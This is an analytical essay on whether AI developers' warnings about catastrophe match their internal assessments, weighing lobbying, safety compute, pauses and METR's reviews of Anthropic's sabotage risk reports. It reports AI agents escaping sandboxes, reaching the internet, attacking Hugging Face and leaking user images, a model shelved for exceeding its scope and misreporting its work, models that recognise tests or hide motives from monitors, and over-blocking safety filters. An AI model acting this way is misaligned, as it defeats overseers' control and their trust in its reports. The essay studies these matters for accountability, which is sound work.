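In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should set up an agency to license the most capable AI models. A month later TIME published documents obtained from the European Commission under freedom-of-information rules. They showed that in September 2022 OpenAI had argued to European officials that GPT-3, then its best-known model, was not in itself "high-risk" under the draft AI Act. A high-risk label would have brought strict duties on transparency and human oversight.

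The two statements concern different threats, so they are less contradictory than they look. "High-risk" was a legal category for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, while Altman proposed licences for future models much more powerful than GPT-3. The statements were also eight months apart, and ChatGPT came out in between. The remedies are harder to reconcile, because OpenAI was praising regulation in general while trying to lighten the most advanced actual law. Its lobbying shows that it wanted rules to apply more to later models and risky uses than to the products it was selling, but does not show what it thought the danger was.

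In May 2025 Altman reversed the position he had taken before Congress in 2023, telling senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind in those two years, though OpenAI's models had become more capable, which by his 2023 reasoning should have strengthened the case for licences. The politics had also changed. Two months before he testified, OpenAI had asked the Trump administration to shield developers from state AI laws, citing competition with China.

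In 2026 his statements to different audiences were more consistent. By his own account, he had raised pacing with White House officials by July. On 12 September he wrote publicly, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and added that this had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks", as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports. The claim about discussions at OpenAI is unusually easy to check because meetings leave calendar entries and notes.

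OpenAI's account to investors was not yet public. The company filed confidentially for its own IPO in June, but Altman signalled that it would not go ahead while safety risks were mounting, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI's private lobbying in 2026 may also take time to become public. The 2022 paper became public after nine months, and only because a journalist asked for it.

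### What the world's largest companies say

Anthropic and OpenAI are unusual in talking about catastrophe at all. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined what 200 of the world's largest listed companies say about AI risk. The sample included the 100 largest by market value in December 2025 and a random 100 from the next 900.

The researchers collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for terms related to AI and its risks. A language model then coded each matching passage against a list of 24 risks. The researchers counted a statement as an "acknowledgement" if the company recognised that a risk existed or was relevant, whether or not it described a response. Human reviewers checked the evidence and made the final decision for each company and risk.

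The document coding was less clear-cut than in the ExxonMobil study. When two people independently judged whether a passage acknowledged any risk, their agreement beyond chance was between 0.43 and 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model's labels matched the people's labels somewhat better than the people's labels matched each other. Corporate writing about AI seems hard to classify, so small differences between companies are unreliable.

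The main results are large enough to hold despite this. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. To estimate the share among the largest 1,000, the researchers counted each of the 100 randomly chosen companies as nine. They estimated that 62% acknowledged none, plus or minus about eight points, which implies that roughly 65 of the 100 randomly chosen companies acknowledged none.

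| Risk | Share of the 100 largest that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% |
| Misalignment | 2% |
| Racing at the expense of safety | 0% |
| Concentration of power | 0% |

Saeri and colleagues compared these shares with the judgements of 272 AI risk experts, who had rated how likely each risk was to do severe harm by 2030, and found no clear relationship. The experts placed racing, concentration of power and dangerous capabilities among the five most severe risks, but companies hardly mentioned any of them. Rivalry was also missing from METR's table of frontier safety policies.

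Thirteen of the 100 largest companies develop general-purpose AI, among them Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of them acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged the risk of misalignment, the usual starting point for loss of control. If fear of lawsuits forced every AI company to mention misalignment, more than two of the thirteen would have done so. The warning in Anthropic's prospectus may therefore be slightly stronger evidence of its beliefs than the legal incentives alone suggest. However, most of the thirteen earn their money from other businesses and have less reason to describe AI risks to shareholders.

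The figure of two may also be too low. The researchers left out system cards and most interviews and speeches, where an AI developer is most likely to discuss a misbehaving model. They sampled companies by stock-market value, so they omitted OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed at the time. They emailed 178 companies to ask for corrections, and 16 replied.

The study also can't show that any company understated a risk. A bank that never mentions misalignment may never have thought about it. Saeri and colleagues compared what companies left out with the opinions of outside experts, but finding a gap between a company's public statements and its internal views would require the company's own assessment. Their results do show that large companies normally say little or nothing about catastrophe.

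### Are the warnings marketing?

A developer's warnings can also advertise its product, because a system that sounds dangerous also sounds capable. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or promoting its products as so capable that they are dangerous. Anthropic had suggested in a blog post, days after filing confidentially for its IPO, that the world might benefit from slower AI development.

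Warnings can also win a developer favourable rules. The economist George Stigler argued in the 1970s that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them and shape it for their own benefit. Some of Amodei's proposals would suit Anthropic. He wanted an antitrust waiver so that leading developers could agree on limits to progress, and measures against "distillation", in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Permanent embedded evaluators would also be harder for small developers to afford than for Anthropic, which hoped to raise $100 billion.

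President Trump, who called fear of AI a "hoax", asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Stigler's theory suggests that industry leaders seek regulation that would bankrupt others.

Amodei has heard these accusations for years, and his September essay mentioned "hype", "doomerism" and regulatory capture. When *60 Minutes* put a similar criticism to him in November 2025, he replied that people could already verify some of his claims and that the rest depended on the future. "We're calling it as best we can," he said, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

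His defenders can also argue that if talk of catastrophe sold software, large companies such as Alphabet and Meta would not be so quiet about it. This is a reasonable argument against the claim that warnings are generally profitable, but it is a weaker defense of Anthropic, because a reputation for worrying about safety may be worth more when only one or two companies have it. The Associated Press observed that AI's risks, combined with its potential, are in some ways Anthropic's main selling point.

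A prospectus that describes frightening risks can persuade some investors that the technology is powerful and others that the company will face legal action. Trevor Noren, of the investment research firm Sage Road Research, told the Los Angeles Times that small investors had "every reason to question" whether Anthropic could grow safely.

Much of the argument is about motive, which doesn't settle whether a company is inflating a threat. An executive who enjoys the publicity but sincerely expects disaster is not claiming more than he believes. To show threat inflation, critics would need Anthropic's internal assessment, which neither side has produced. But the explanations lead to different predictions, and outsiders can check several of these.

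A company using danger as advertising should sound most alarmed in its sales material and its pitch to shareholders, where alarm brings in money. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic did the reverse, because Amodei frightened the public in September and the company reassured investors in October. This is evidence against the claim that the warnings were marketing aimed at shareholders, but it fits a company that wants the public to demand rules and shareholders to stay calm. To tell whether Anthropic had that motive or sincerely believed its warnings, a critic would need its presentations to large customers and investors, as well as the document its lawyers approved.

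The threats a company chooses to publicise are another clue to whether its public account matches its internal assessment. A company that wants to advertise its product would rather describe dangers that make the product look brilliant, such as hacking the internet, than dangers that make the company look careless. It therefore gains less advertising value if it volunteers that its safeguards failed or that it can't trust its own tests. Anthropic made the second admission in its prospectus, where it had a strong legal reason to do so.

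A critic could test for regulatory capture by listing every rule a developer has asked for or opposed and estimating what each would cost the developer and its competitors. A developer might support rules that cost its rivals more because it seeks capture or because it believes the threat is real, but capture is a poor explanation for supporting a rule that costs the developer more. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators is a partial example of such support, because Anthropic adopted it without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised the same only afterwards.

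Dated forecasts offer a slower test. Amodei's window of six to twelve months runs from March to September 2027. If it closes without any such swarm, and without safeguards that plausibly prevented one, someone who meant the forecast should say that he was wrong and explain why, while someone who was using it to sell will more likely move the date back another six to twelve months.

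## What spending, security and release decisions reveal

A company can easily give every audience the same account of a danger without believing it. Acting on the danger usually means giving up more. Outsiders can see some of what a developer spends on safety, which models it delays and whom it refuses to sell to. They can then ask whether a company that didn't have the stated fear would have done the same.

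### Costly signals

The economist Michael Spence set out the basic idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can see her education. In his example, an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1. Each unit of education costs the able worker 0.5 and the less able worker 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, getting those 1.5 units leaves the able worker with 1.25 and the less able worker with 0.5. Either would have 1 without studying, so only the able worker studies. Employers can then use education to tell the two apart, even if it teaches them nothing.

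An expensive decision is evidence that a developer has a particular ability or belief only if the decision would be less worthwhile for a developer without it. A developer that postpones a profitable model loses the same sales whether or not it fears the model, but only a developer that fears the model expects the delay to avoid a disaster.

An investigator can use likelihood ratios to weigh actions as well as emails. Suppose a company delays a release, and that it would do so 50% of the time if it sincerely feared the model and 10% of the time if it didn't. The ratio is 5, so someone who started with even odds should now put the chance that the fear is sincere at 83%. Now suppose a government had been pressing for the delay, so that the company would have agreed to it 75% of the time if it feared the model and 60% of the time if it didn't. The ratio is then 1.25, and the probability rises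 only from 50% to 56%.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol under that kind of pressure in June 2026. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reported that the White House had asked the company to limit its next model to government-approved users. About 20 partners had access at first, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist*, and OpenAI said publicly that this process should not become the long-term default. The restriction reflected the government's caution, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI feared its own model.

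A company may also have several reasons for a decision and mention only the most flattering. In September, Altman cited safety when he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, Hindustan Times reported. But in June, Semafor had relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI was considering a delay because stock market volatility had unnerved its executives.

Another common mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Two independent delays, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, have a combined ratio of 25 and would raise a probability of 50% to 96%. But if a company delays a model and then cancels the launch event, the cancellation follows from the delay and adds no further evidence.

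Arguments about Anthropic's record can treat related actions as separate pieces of evidence. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed actions that he thought fitted badly with the company's warnings, and Amodei replied with a list of safety measures that had cost it money. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* covers both lists. Calvin's includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, an in-house chip team, and heavy spending on speeding up AI research, but these largely come from one decision to stay at the frontier. Amodei's includes support for export controls on China, a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, and measures against distillation, which also stem from his view of China. A reader who multiplied a separate likelihood ratio for every entry could become nearly certain that Anthropic's warnings match its internal assessment, or that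 they don't, depending on whose list she used.

### How much computing power goes to safety

Loss of control is a good test case because both companies say they take it seriously. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* includes it among the risks that require governments to play a larger role. A developer that believes the risk is serious should be funding research on how to control its models, and much of that research needs computing power that could otherwise go into making the next model more capable.

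In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported this spending as a share of the computing power the company used for AI research and development. Safety received about 6% during the week of 13 to 20 July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* For research that AI systems drove, the share was about 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as examples of safety work.

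Safety research's six per cent share of computing power may understate Anthropic's safety work, although it looks small for a company that warns of catastrophe. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic considers the estimate conservative and says some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. For example, a laboratory could employ a hundred people to read model transcripts and barely change the percentage.

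Other details make the figure less impressive. It is a share of research computing, so if research used half of Anthropic's chips, safety would have had only 3% of the total. Some alignment work also makes models follow instructions better, which customers would pay for even if nobody feared losing control. The sample week ended the day before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the figure can't show whether Anthropic responded by spending more. Anthropic's prospectus, as Hindustan Times noted, describes safety work as "resource-intensive" without giving an amount.

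Nobody has established how much a sincerely worried developer would spend on safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a developer that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In his baseline simulation, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These results depend on assumptions about how much the research would reduce the risk, which is the hardest thing to know. A developer that accepted the results would have a strong reason to devote more computing power to safety whether it put the risk at 25% or at 75%. If a company gives safety research a low share, it may therefore doubt that the research would work rather than doubt the danger.

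Changes in the share will be easier to interpret than its level. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly. If its warnings become more urgent over the next year while the share stays at 6%, Anthropic will need to explain the discrepancy.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

OpenAI made a more ambitious commitment in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It warned that it had no solution for preventing such a system from "going rogue", and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

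Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received close to that amount. His half-dozen anonymous sources said OpenAI's leaders also routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Leike supported part of this account under his own name, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute".

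The promise was also vaguer and smaller than it sounded. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the fourth year. It covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, 5% of the 2023 amount would have been about 0.6% of capacity two years later, so OpenAI could have kept its promise using a small share of its computing power.

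That makes the failure to keep the promise more revealing. It shows that when control research competed with other work for chips, the executives who allocated them usually put the other work first. It doesn't show that OpenAI's leaders thought the danger was imaginary, because every team wanted chips and products brought in revenue immediately.

The sources disagreed about when the team's access problems began. Five said access worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever took part in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. Another said the team had faced the problem from the beginning. If the five are right, OpenAI may have made the promise in good faith and abandoned it after a power struggle. If the other source is right, the budget did not match the public commitment even at the start. OpenAI's quarterly allocations for late 2023 would show which account is correct.

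### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The company resumed training and internal use of its frontier models eleven days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

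The pause cost OpenAI money, but the amount is hard to estimate. According to Epoch AI, Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, or about $137 million a day. If the pause had left every chip idle, it would have wasted about $1.5 billion. But OpenAI kept serving customers and used some of its computing power to test its defences, so the true cost was probably much lower.

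OpenAI was also under pressure when it announced the pause. On the same day, it disclosed that its agents had visited government websites and leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, according to Hindustan Times. Concern for its reputation alone might well have led it to pause.

OpenAI's actions during the pause are better evidence than its announcement. OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own containment, and afterwards published the embarrassing results. The agents had escaped from their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model that had caused the incident. A company that wanted only to calm its critics could instead have waited two weeks and declared the problem solved. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environments OpenAI built for training and testing.

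All of this rests mainly on OpenAI's own account. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had not verified the company's fixes for other weaknesses they had found earlier in the year. The pause also suggests only that OpenAI's executives believed its current models might break out of a test and damage other people's systems, which had already happened. They could believe that without expecting AI to kill anyone.

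OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Hindustan Times quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users. Both are safety problems, because people can't control a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions. They are also product defects, and few businesses would pay for an assistant with either one. A developer that didn't fear losing control might have held back the same model, so the decision should get a fairly low likelihood ratio.

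OpenAI didn't stop developing more powerful models either. It released a different model that September. In November, it published measurements that included GPT-6.2 and an even stronger internal model, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

The known delay that set Anthropic back most was over a different threat, cyberattacks. Amodei says the company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, because it wanted stronger safeguards first. In the meantime, it gave selected partners access so they could strengthen their defences. He thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. The delay is evidence that Anthropic fears misuse by hackers, but it adds little to the evidence that the company fears losing control of its own models.

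Amodei's example of biological safeguards also concerns misuse. He says that Anthropic's filters block so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them and competitors use this as a selling point. Customers can check this, and the filters put Anthropic at a disadvantage for as long as they stay in place. A company could install strict filters just to avoid lawsuits, but it would then have less reason to make them stricter than its competitors' filters.

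### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Until February 2026, Anthropic's frontier safety policy committed it to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about the risks, a promise directly relevant to loss of control. Version 3 of the policy dropped that commitment. Calvin included the change in his list, and Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic's published reason was the risk of pausing while less careful developers continued.

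The timing of Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to stop suggests that its leaders thought the promise might soon require them to act, although the more obvious interpretation is that they had stopped taking the danger seriously. Such a promise is easy to keep while the conditions for stopping are far away, and a company that thought those conditions were science fiction could have kept it indefinitely for the good publicity. When Anthropic dropped the promise in February, it had its first Mythos-class models and was finding it harder to rule out that its models could automate AI research. Its leaders may have believed in the danger as much as before and still decided that staying at the frontier came first.

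Anthropic announced the change, so people reading the new policy were not misled about it. The public may have been misled in the months before, however. If Anthropic's leaders had already decided in, say, October 2025 that they would never pause alone, the public was relying until February on a planning assumption the company no longer held. Drafts of the new policy would show when the leaders decided this.

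### China as the stated threat

American developers also say they fear that China will take the lead in AI. Altman reportedly told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a huge project to build AGI. *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he was still describing the contest as one between democracies and authoritarian states. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead, and that the United States and its allies should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

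One way to act on this fear is to support limits on selling advanced chips to China. OpenAI's support has varied. In March 2025, it told the Trump administration that it favoured "strict export controls" on China. A framework it proposed in June 2026 had one line about strengthening export controls and did not name China. By October 2026, congressional aides and lobbyists were telling Politico that OpenAI had stopped pushing for strict limits (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*).

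By then, OpenAI had more to lose by speaking up. The chipmaker Nvidia opposed the new limits. It had completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February, and in August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase of a data centre that OpenAI would lease. President Trump was close to Nvidia's chief executive. So OpenAI's executives may have feared China as much as before but decided that saying so wasn't worth a quarrel with either man.

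A few weeks later, the company's position changed again. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*, relayed a Bloomberg report of 12 November that OpenAI had privately told lawmakers it supported tighter controls. OpenAI also published a policy blueprint supporting them, which added a different argument, that a secure American lead in chips would give developers room to slow down responsibly. This position is better evidence of concern about China than the statement of March 2025, because OpenAI put more at risk by taking it while Nvidia was still an investor and supplier. But the private support would have carried little risk if OpenAI expected it to stay private.

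Anthropic has been more consistent. It publicly supported all three of the main chip bills before Congress, and in September it left a technology trade group that was trying to weaken such bills. Amodei says this has caused problems with companies Anthropic depends on. But export controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so it might support the controls even if it did not fear the Chinese state.

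Refusing customers is harder to explain by self-interest. Amodei says that Anthropic was the first frontier company to stop selling AI services to Chinese-controlled companies, including those that buy through other countries, and is still the only one he knows of. OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supply the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). These sales are legal, but the Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having ties to the Chinese military. A company that planned mainly around China's progress would probably have turned these customers away, although OpenAI could argue that China gains far more from owning advanced chips than from renting an American model.

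Protection against theft is another test. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. When Anthropic raised its security standard in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals and most other attackers, but not state-backed hackers specifically targeting the company. Anthropic disclosed this exclusion, so its public account matched its planning. But it planned for a weaker threat than the rhetoric about the Chinese Communist Party would suggest, probably because defending against a determined state is very expensive and slows research. OpenAI's offline training environment may also make theft harder, but OpenAI built it to stop models from escaping, so it is poor evidence that the company fears spies.

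OpenAI's and Anthropic's deals with Gulf states fit a fear of China better than a general fear of authoritarian power. OpenAI has taken money from MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, and in 2025 it announced a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic's investors include Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Neither country is the rival the developers warn about, but neither is a democracy. In a July 2025 memo to staff, which Wired obtained, Amodei acknowledged the objection an outside critic would have made, that accepting Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators, and said that Anthropic would seek it anyway.

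### Why a company that believes the danger may still race

A simple game-theory model shows that AI developers could believe their products might cause a catastrophe and still keep building them, although critics often argue that developers who really believed this would stop.

Two developers each decide whether to race or slow down. Leading is worth 10, a tie 5 and trailing 0. A catastrophe would subtract 100 from each developer's result. Its probability is 2% if both slow down, 6% if one races and 10% if both race. The table gives the first developer's expected result.

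| First developer | If the rival slows down | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0 − 6 = −6 |
| Races | 10 − 6 = 4 | 5 − 10 = −5 |

Racing is better whatever the rival does. If the rival slows down, racing yields 4 instead of 3, and if the rival races, it yields −5 instead of −6. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get −5, although both would have preferred to slow down together and get 3.

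A developer that thought catastrophe was impossible would also race, because racing has the higher payoff in both cases (10 against 5, and 5 against 0). Developers in this game race whether or not they believe in the danger, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing one race should not change anyone's opinion of its sincerity.

Each developer's decision depends on how much its own racing adds to the risk, not on the total risk. Racing gains it 5 and adds four percentage points to the chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 4. If the three probabilities were 50%, 54% and 58%, racing would still be better by the same margin. A developer could therefore think a catastrophe was more likely than not and still race, if it thought its own contribution was small.

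Anthropic's leaders reason in roughly this way. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it is at the frontier. The company's prospectus describes a steady succession of new models as "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace.

But the conclusion depends on the numbers. In the game, the harm from a catastrophe is only 20 times what a developer gains by racing. If it were more than 25 times, slowing down would be better whatever the rival did. People who say that AI could kill everyone presumably put the harm at far more than 25 times the value of a commercial advantage. If they put it at 1,000 times, they should race only if they believe that doing so adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, or that it reduces the risk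 by keeping a more reckless company out of the lead.

A developer that races to build AI it calls dangerous may still believe its own warnings, but racing implies a belief about how much its own work adds to the danger. Outsiders can ask for that estimate and the evidence behind it. An executive who wants to race anyway has an obvious motive to believe the added danger is tiny.

### Conduct that the race does not explain

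Fear of falling behind can't excuse a developer for neglecting cheap precautions. Suppose a safeguard costs 0.1 and reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. To a developer that believes in the danger, the safeguard is worth 1, ten times its price, whether or not the rival races. A developer that doesn't believe in the danger would save its money. If believers would neglect such a safeguard 10% of the time and nonbelievers 50% of the time, an observer who saw a 50% chance that the developer's fear was sincere should lower it to 17% after finding the safeguard missing.

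Monitoring a company's own AI agents is a precaution of this kind, at least compared with the cost of training a model. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automatic monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. According to Mint, the monitor assessed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A company that regarded loss of control as a marketing story would have little reason to build such a system, although monitoring also catches ordinary mistakes. Anthropic admitted in August that the monitoring did not cover all its use of agents and that there were simple ways to disable it. If those weaknesses are cheap to fix, how quickly Anthropic fixes them will be better evidence of how seriously it takes the threat than anything it publishes on the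 subject.

Outsiders have to be careful about assuming that a precaution would have taken little money or time. The OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack asked for something executives thought would delay a release, so the race can explain part of the refusal. It is harder to explain the rejection of the Superalignment team's small requests for extra chips that way. A safeguard may also be missing only because nobody was responsible for it. Inaction is stronger evidence of the company's internal assessment if an executive knew about the problem, knew it would take little to fix and still did nothing.

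Developers can also offer to slow down if others do the same and everyone can check. In the game, moving from a race to a joint slowdown improves the result from −5 to 3 for a developer that believes in the danger. A developer that sees no danger gains nothing, because a tie is worth 5 either way, and it would refuse if checking were any burden. But a developer that is behind may want a slowdown only to stop the leader getting further ahead. An offer is therefore better evidence that a developer believes in the danger when it comes from the leader.

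A company also risks little by making an offer that nobody expects others to accept. Altman said in July 2026 that he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). Amodei's essay made most of Anthropic's slowdown depend on other companies and governments. Both statements would mean more if they specified what the company would limit, by how much, and who would check. Anthropic says it would expect its measurements, including how it allocates computing power, to shift if developers coordinated on pace. It could strengthen this statement by naming the shares of computing power it would accept.

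Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, show what a specific offer might look like. Each company would log all the computing power it used, with details such as the user and the model, then classify each job and publish the totals. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's computing power without a slowdown and 20% during one, when customers get 51%. They think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. That would be accurate enough to detect a fall from 66% to 20%.

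The lack of verification tools is a real obstacle to a joint slowdown. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to speed up work on verification technology so that parties that don't trust each other can make agreements. A developer that wants such an agreement doesn't have to wait for a government to start logging its own computing power in a form others could audit.

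In November, Jakub Pachocki's essay on industry-wide limits included OpenAI's internal measurements of perplexity, which show how well a model predicts text after pretraining. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Because of that disadvantage, publishing the figures is better evidence than general support for a slowdown. But the figures leave out improvements made after pretraining, which Mowshowitz thinks accounted for almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. A company could accept a limit on perplexity and still make its models much more capable. OpenAI's support for limits would be more convincing if it proposed one that its own next model would exceed.

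## What outside reviewers find when they read the internal assessment

A company's spending and release decisions give only indirect evidence of what it has concluded about a danger. The most direct check is for an outsider to read the internal assessment and say publicly whether the published version represents it fairly. METR has done this for three of Anthropic's risk assessments.

METR examined whether Anthropic misled the public by cutting material from its assessment, and whether the assessment's conclusions were right. The first question matters more for finding a gap between the public and internal accounts, because a company can publish a mistaken assessment in full. But METR learned more by questioning the conclusions.

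### The pilot of October 2025

Anthropic (2025) published a report on the risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. The report was practice for duties Anthropic might later have under its safety policy. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. It also published two reviews of the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic gave the reviewers. They received the full draft, a copy showing Anthropic's planned cuts, a draft of the internal review, sample test data, and the evidence behind Anthropic's earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 had not reached its threshold for autonomy.

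METR examined what kind of material the cuts covered, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. Most of the missing text concerned how Anthropic trains its models. METR found the cuts justified on balance and confirmed that the public version marked every one. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also described in general terms some evidence it had removed about how its models differed.

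METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. In one answer, Anthropic said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and training can make it less reliable for this purpose. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

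There is no sign that Anthropic knew this and hid it, so the mistake was in the internal assessment. METR found it by asking for the evidence, and comparing the public and private drafts would not have exposed it.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's, which is encouraging but weak evidence.

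The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Their main objections were that a model might hide bad motives without writing them down, that it might recognise when it was being tested, and that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. Between an earlier version of the review and the final one, the number of significant objections fell from six to three and the number of minor ones from 17 to nine, largely because Anthropic had improved its report. Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before publication and changed nothing.

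### Claude Opus 4.6

METR began its next review on 11 February 2026. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Anthropic had cut five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought all five cuts were reasonable, but it objected to some of the labels and said Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. The cut text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

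But the public also lacked information that Anthropic had never put in the report. For example, Anthropic told METR privately that one of its tests of covert misbehaviour had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable than the published score suggested. If Anthropic knew this when it published the score, it slightly inflated the threat. If it found out later, it had still not corrected the report by 3 March, when it sent METR a revised version.

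METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included such information. This seriously limits redaction review as a way of finding gaps. A reviewer can assess a passage that the company has blacked out, but the redactions don't reveal a caveat that never reached the public draft, like some of those missing from the Iraq white paper.

METR again agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had two main disagreements with the argument. It said Anthropic had not shown how much the model's ability to recognise alignment tests affected their results, and METR knew of misbehaviour that those tests had missed. It also said Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

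Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR had mostly accepted Anthropic's claim that its training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, and it fully accepted the claim in its review of the revised text. METR's two main disagreements remained. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommended its review of the original text, which records what Anthropic first claimed.

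Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the reviews but did not use it, and METR reworded only one minor point, to reveal less about the model's training. The veto was also weakened because METR was free to tell people that a review was under way, and they would have asked why if none had appeared.

### The survey of 16 employees

METR came closest to finding a gap in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. That case rested mainly on the survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

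| Stage | Answers |
|---|---|
| At first | 11 said it was unlikely, 3 that it was likely, 2 that it was already possible |
| After Anthropic contacted the five who had not said "unlikely" | 15 said it was unlikely, 1 never answered directly |
| In the risk report | "None of the participants" believed the model met the threshold |

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) called the "none" inaccurate because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also worried that employees might feel pressured to give more reassuring answers in conversation, though it had no reason to think the pressure had been strong in this case.

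The wording of the survey was a bigger problem. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "less than 50%", so the result would have been the same whether all 16 put the chance at 40% or at zero. Anthropic had also told them that the survey would help it decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold, and had labelled the key question as being about abilities "we don't expect to see".

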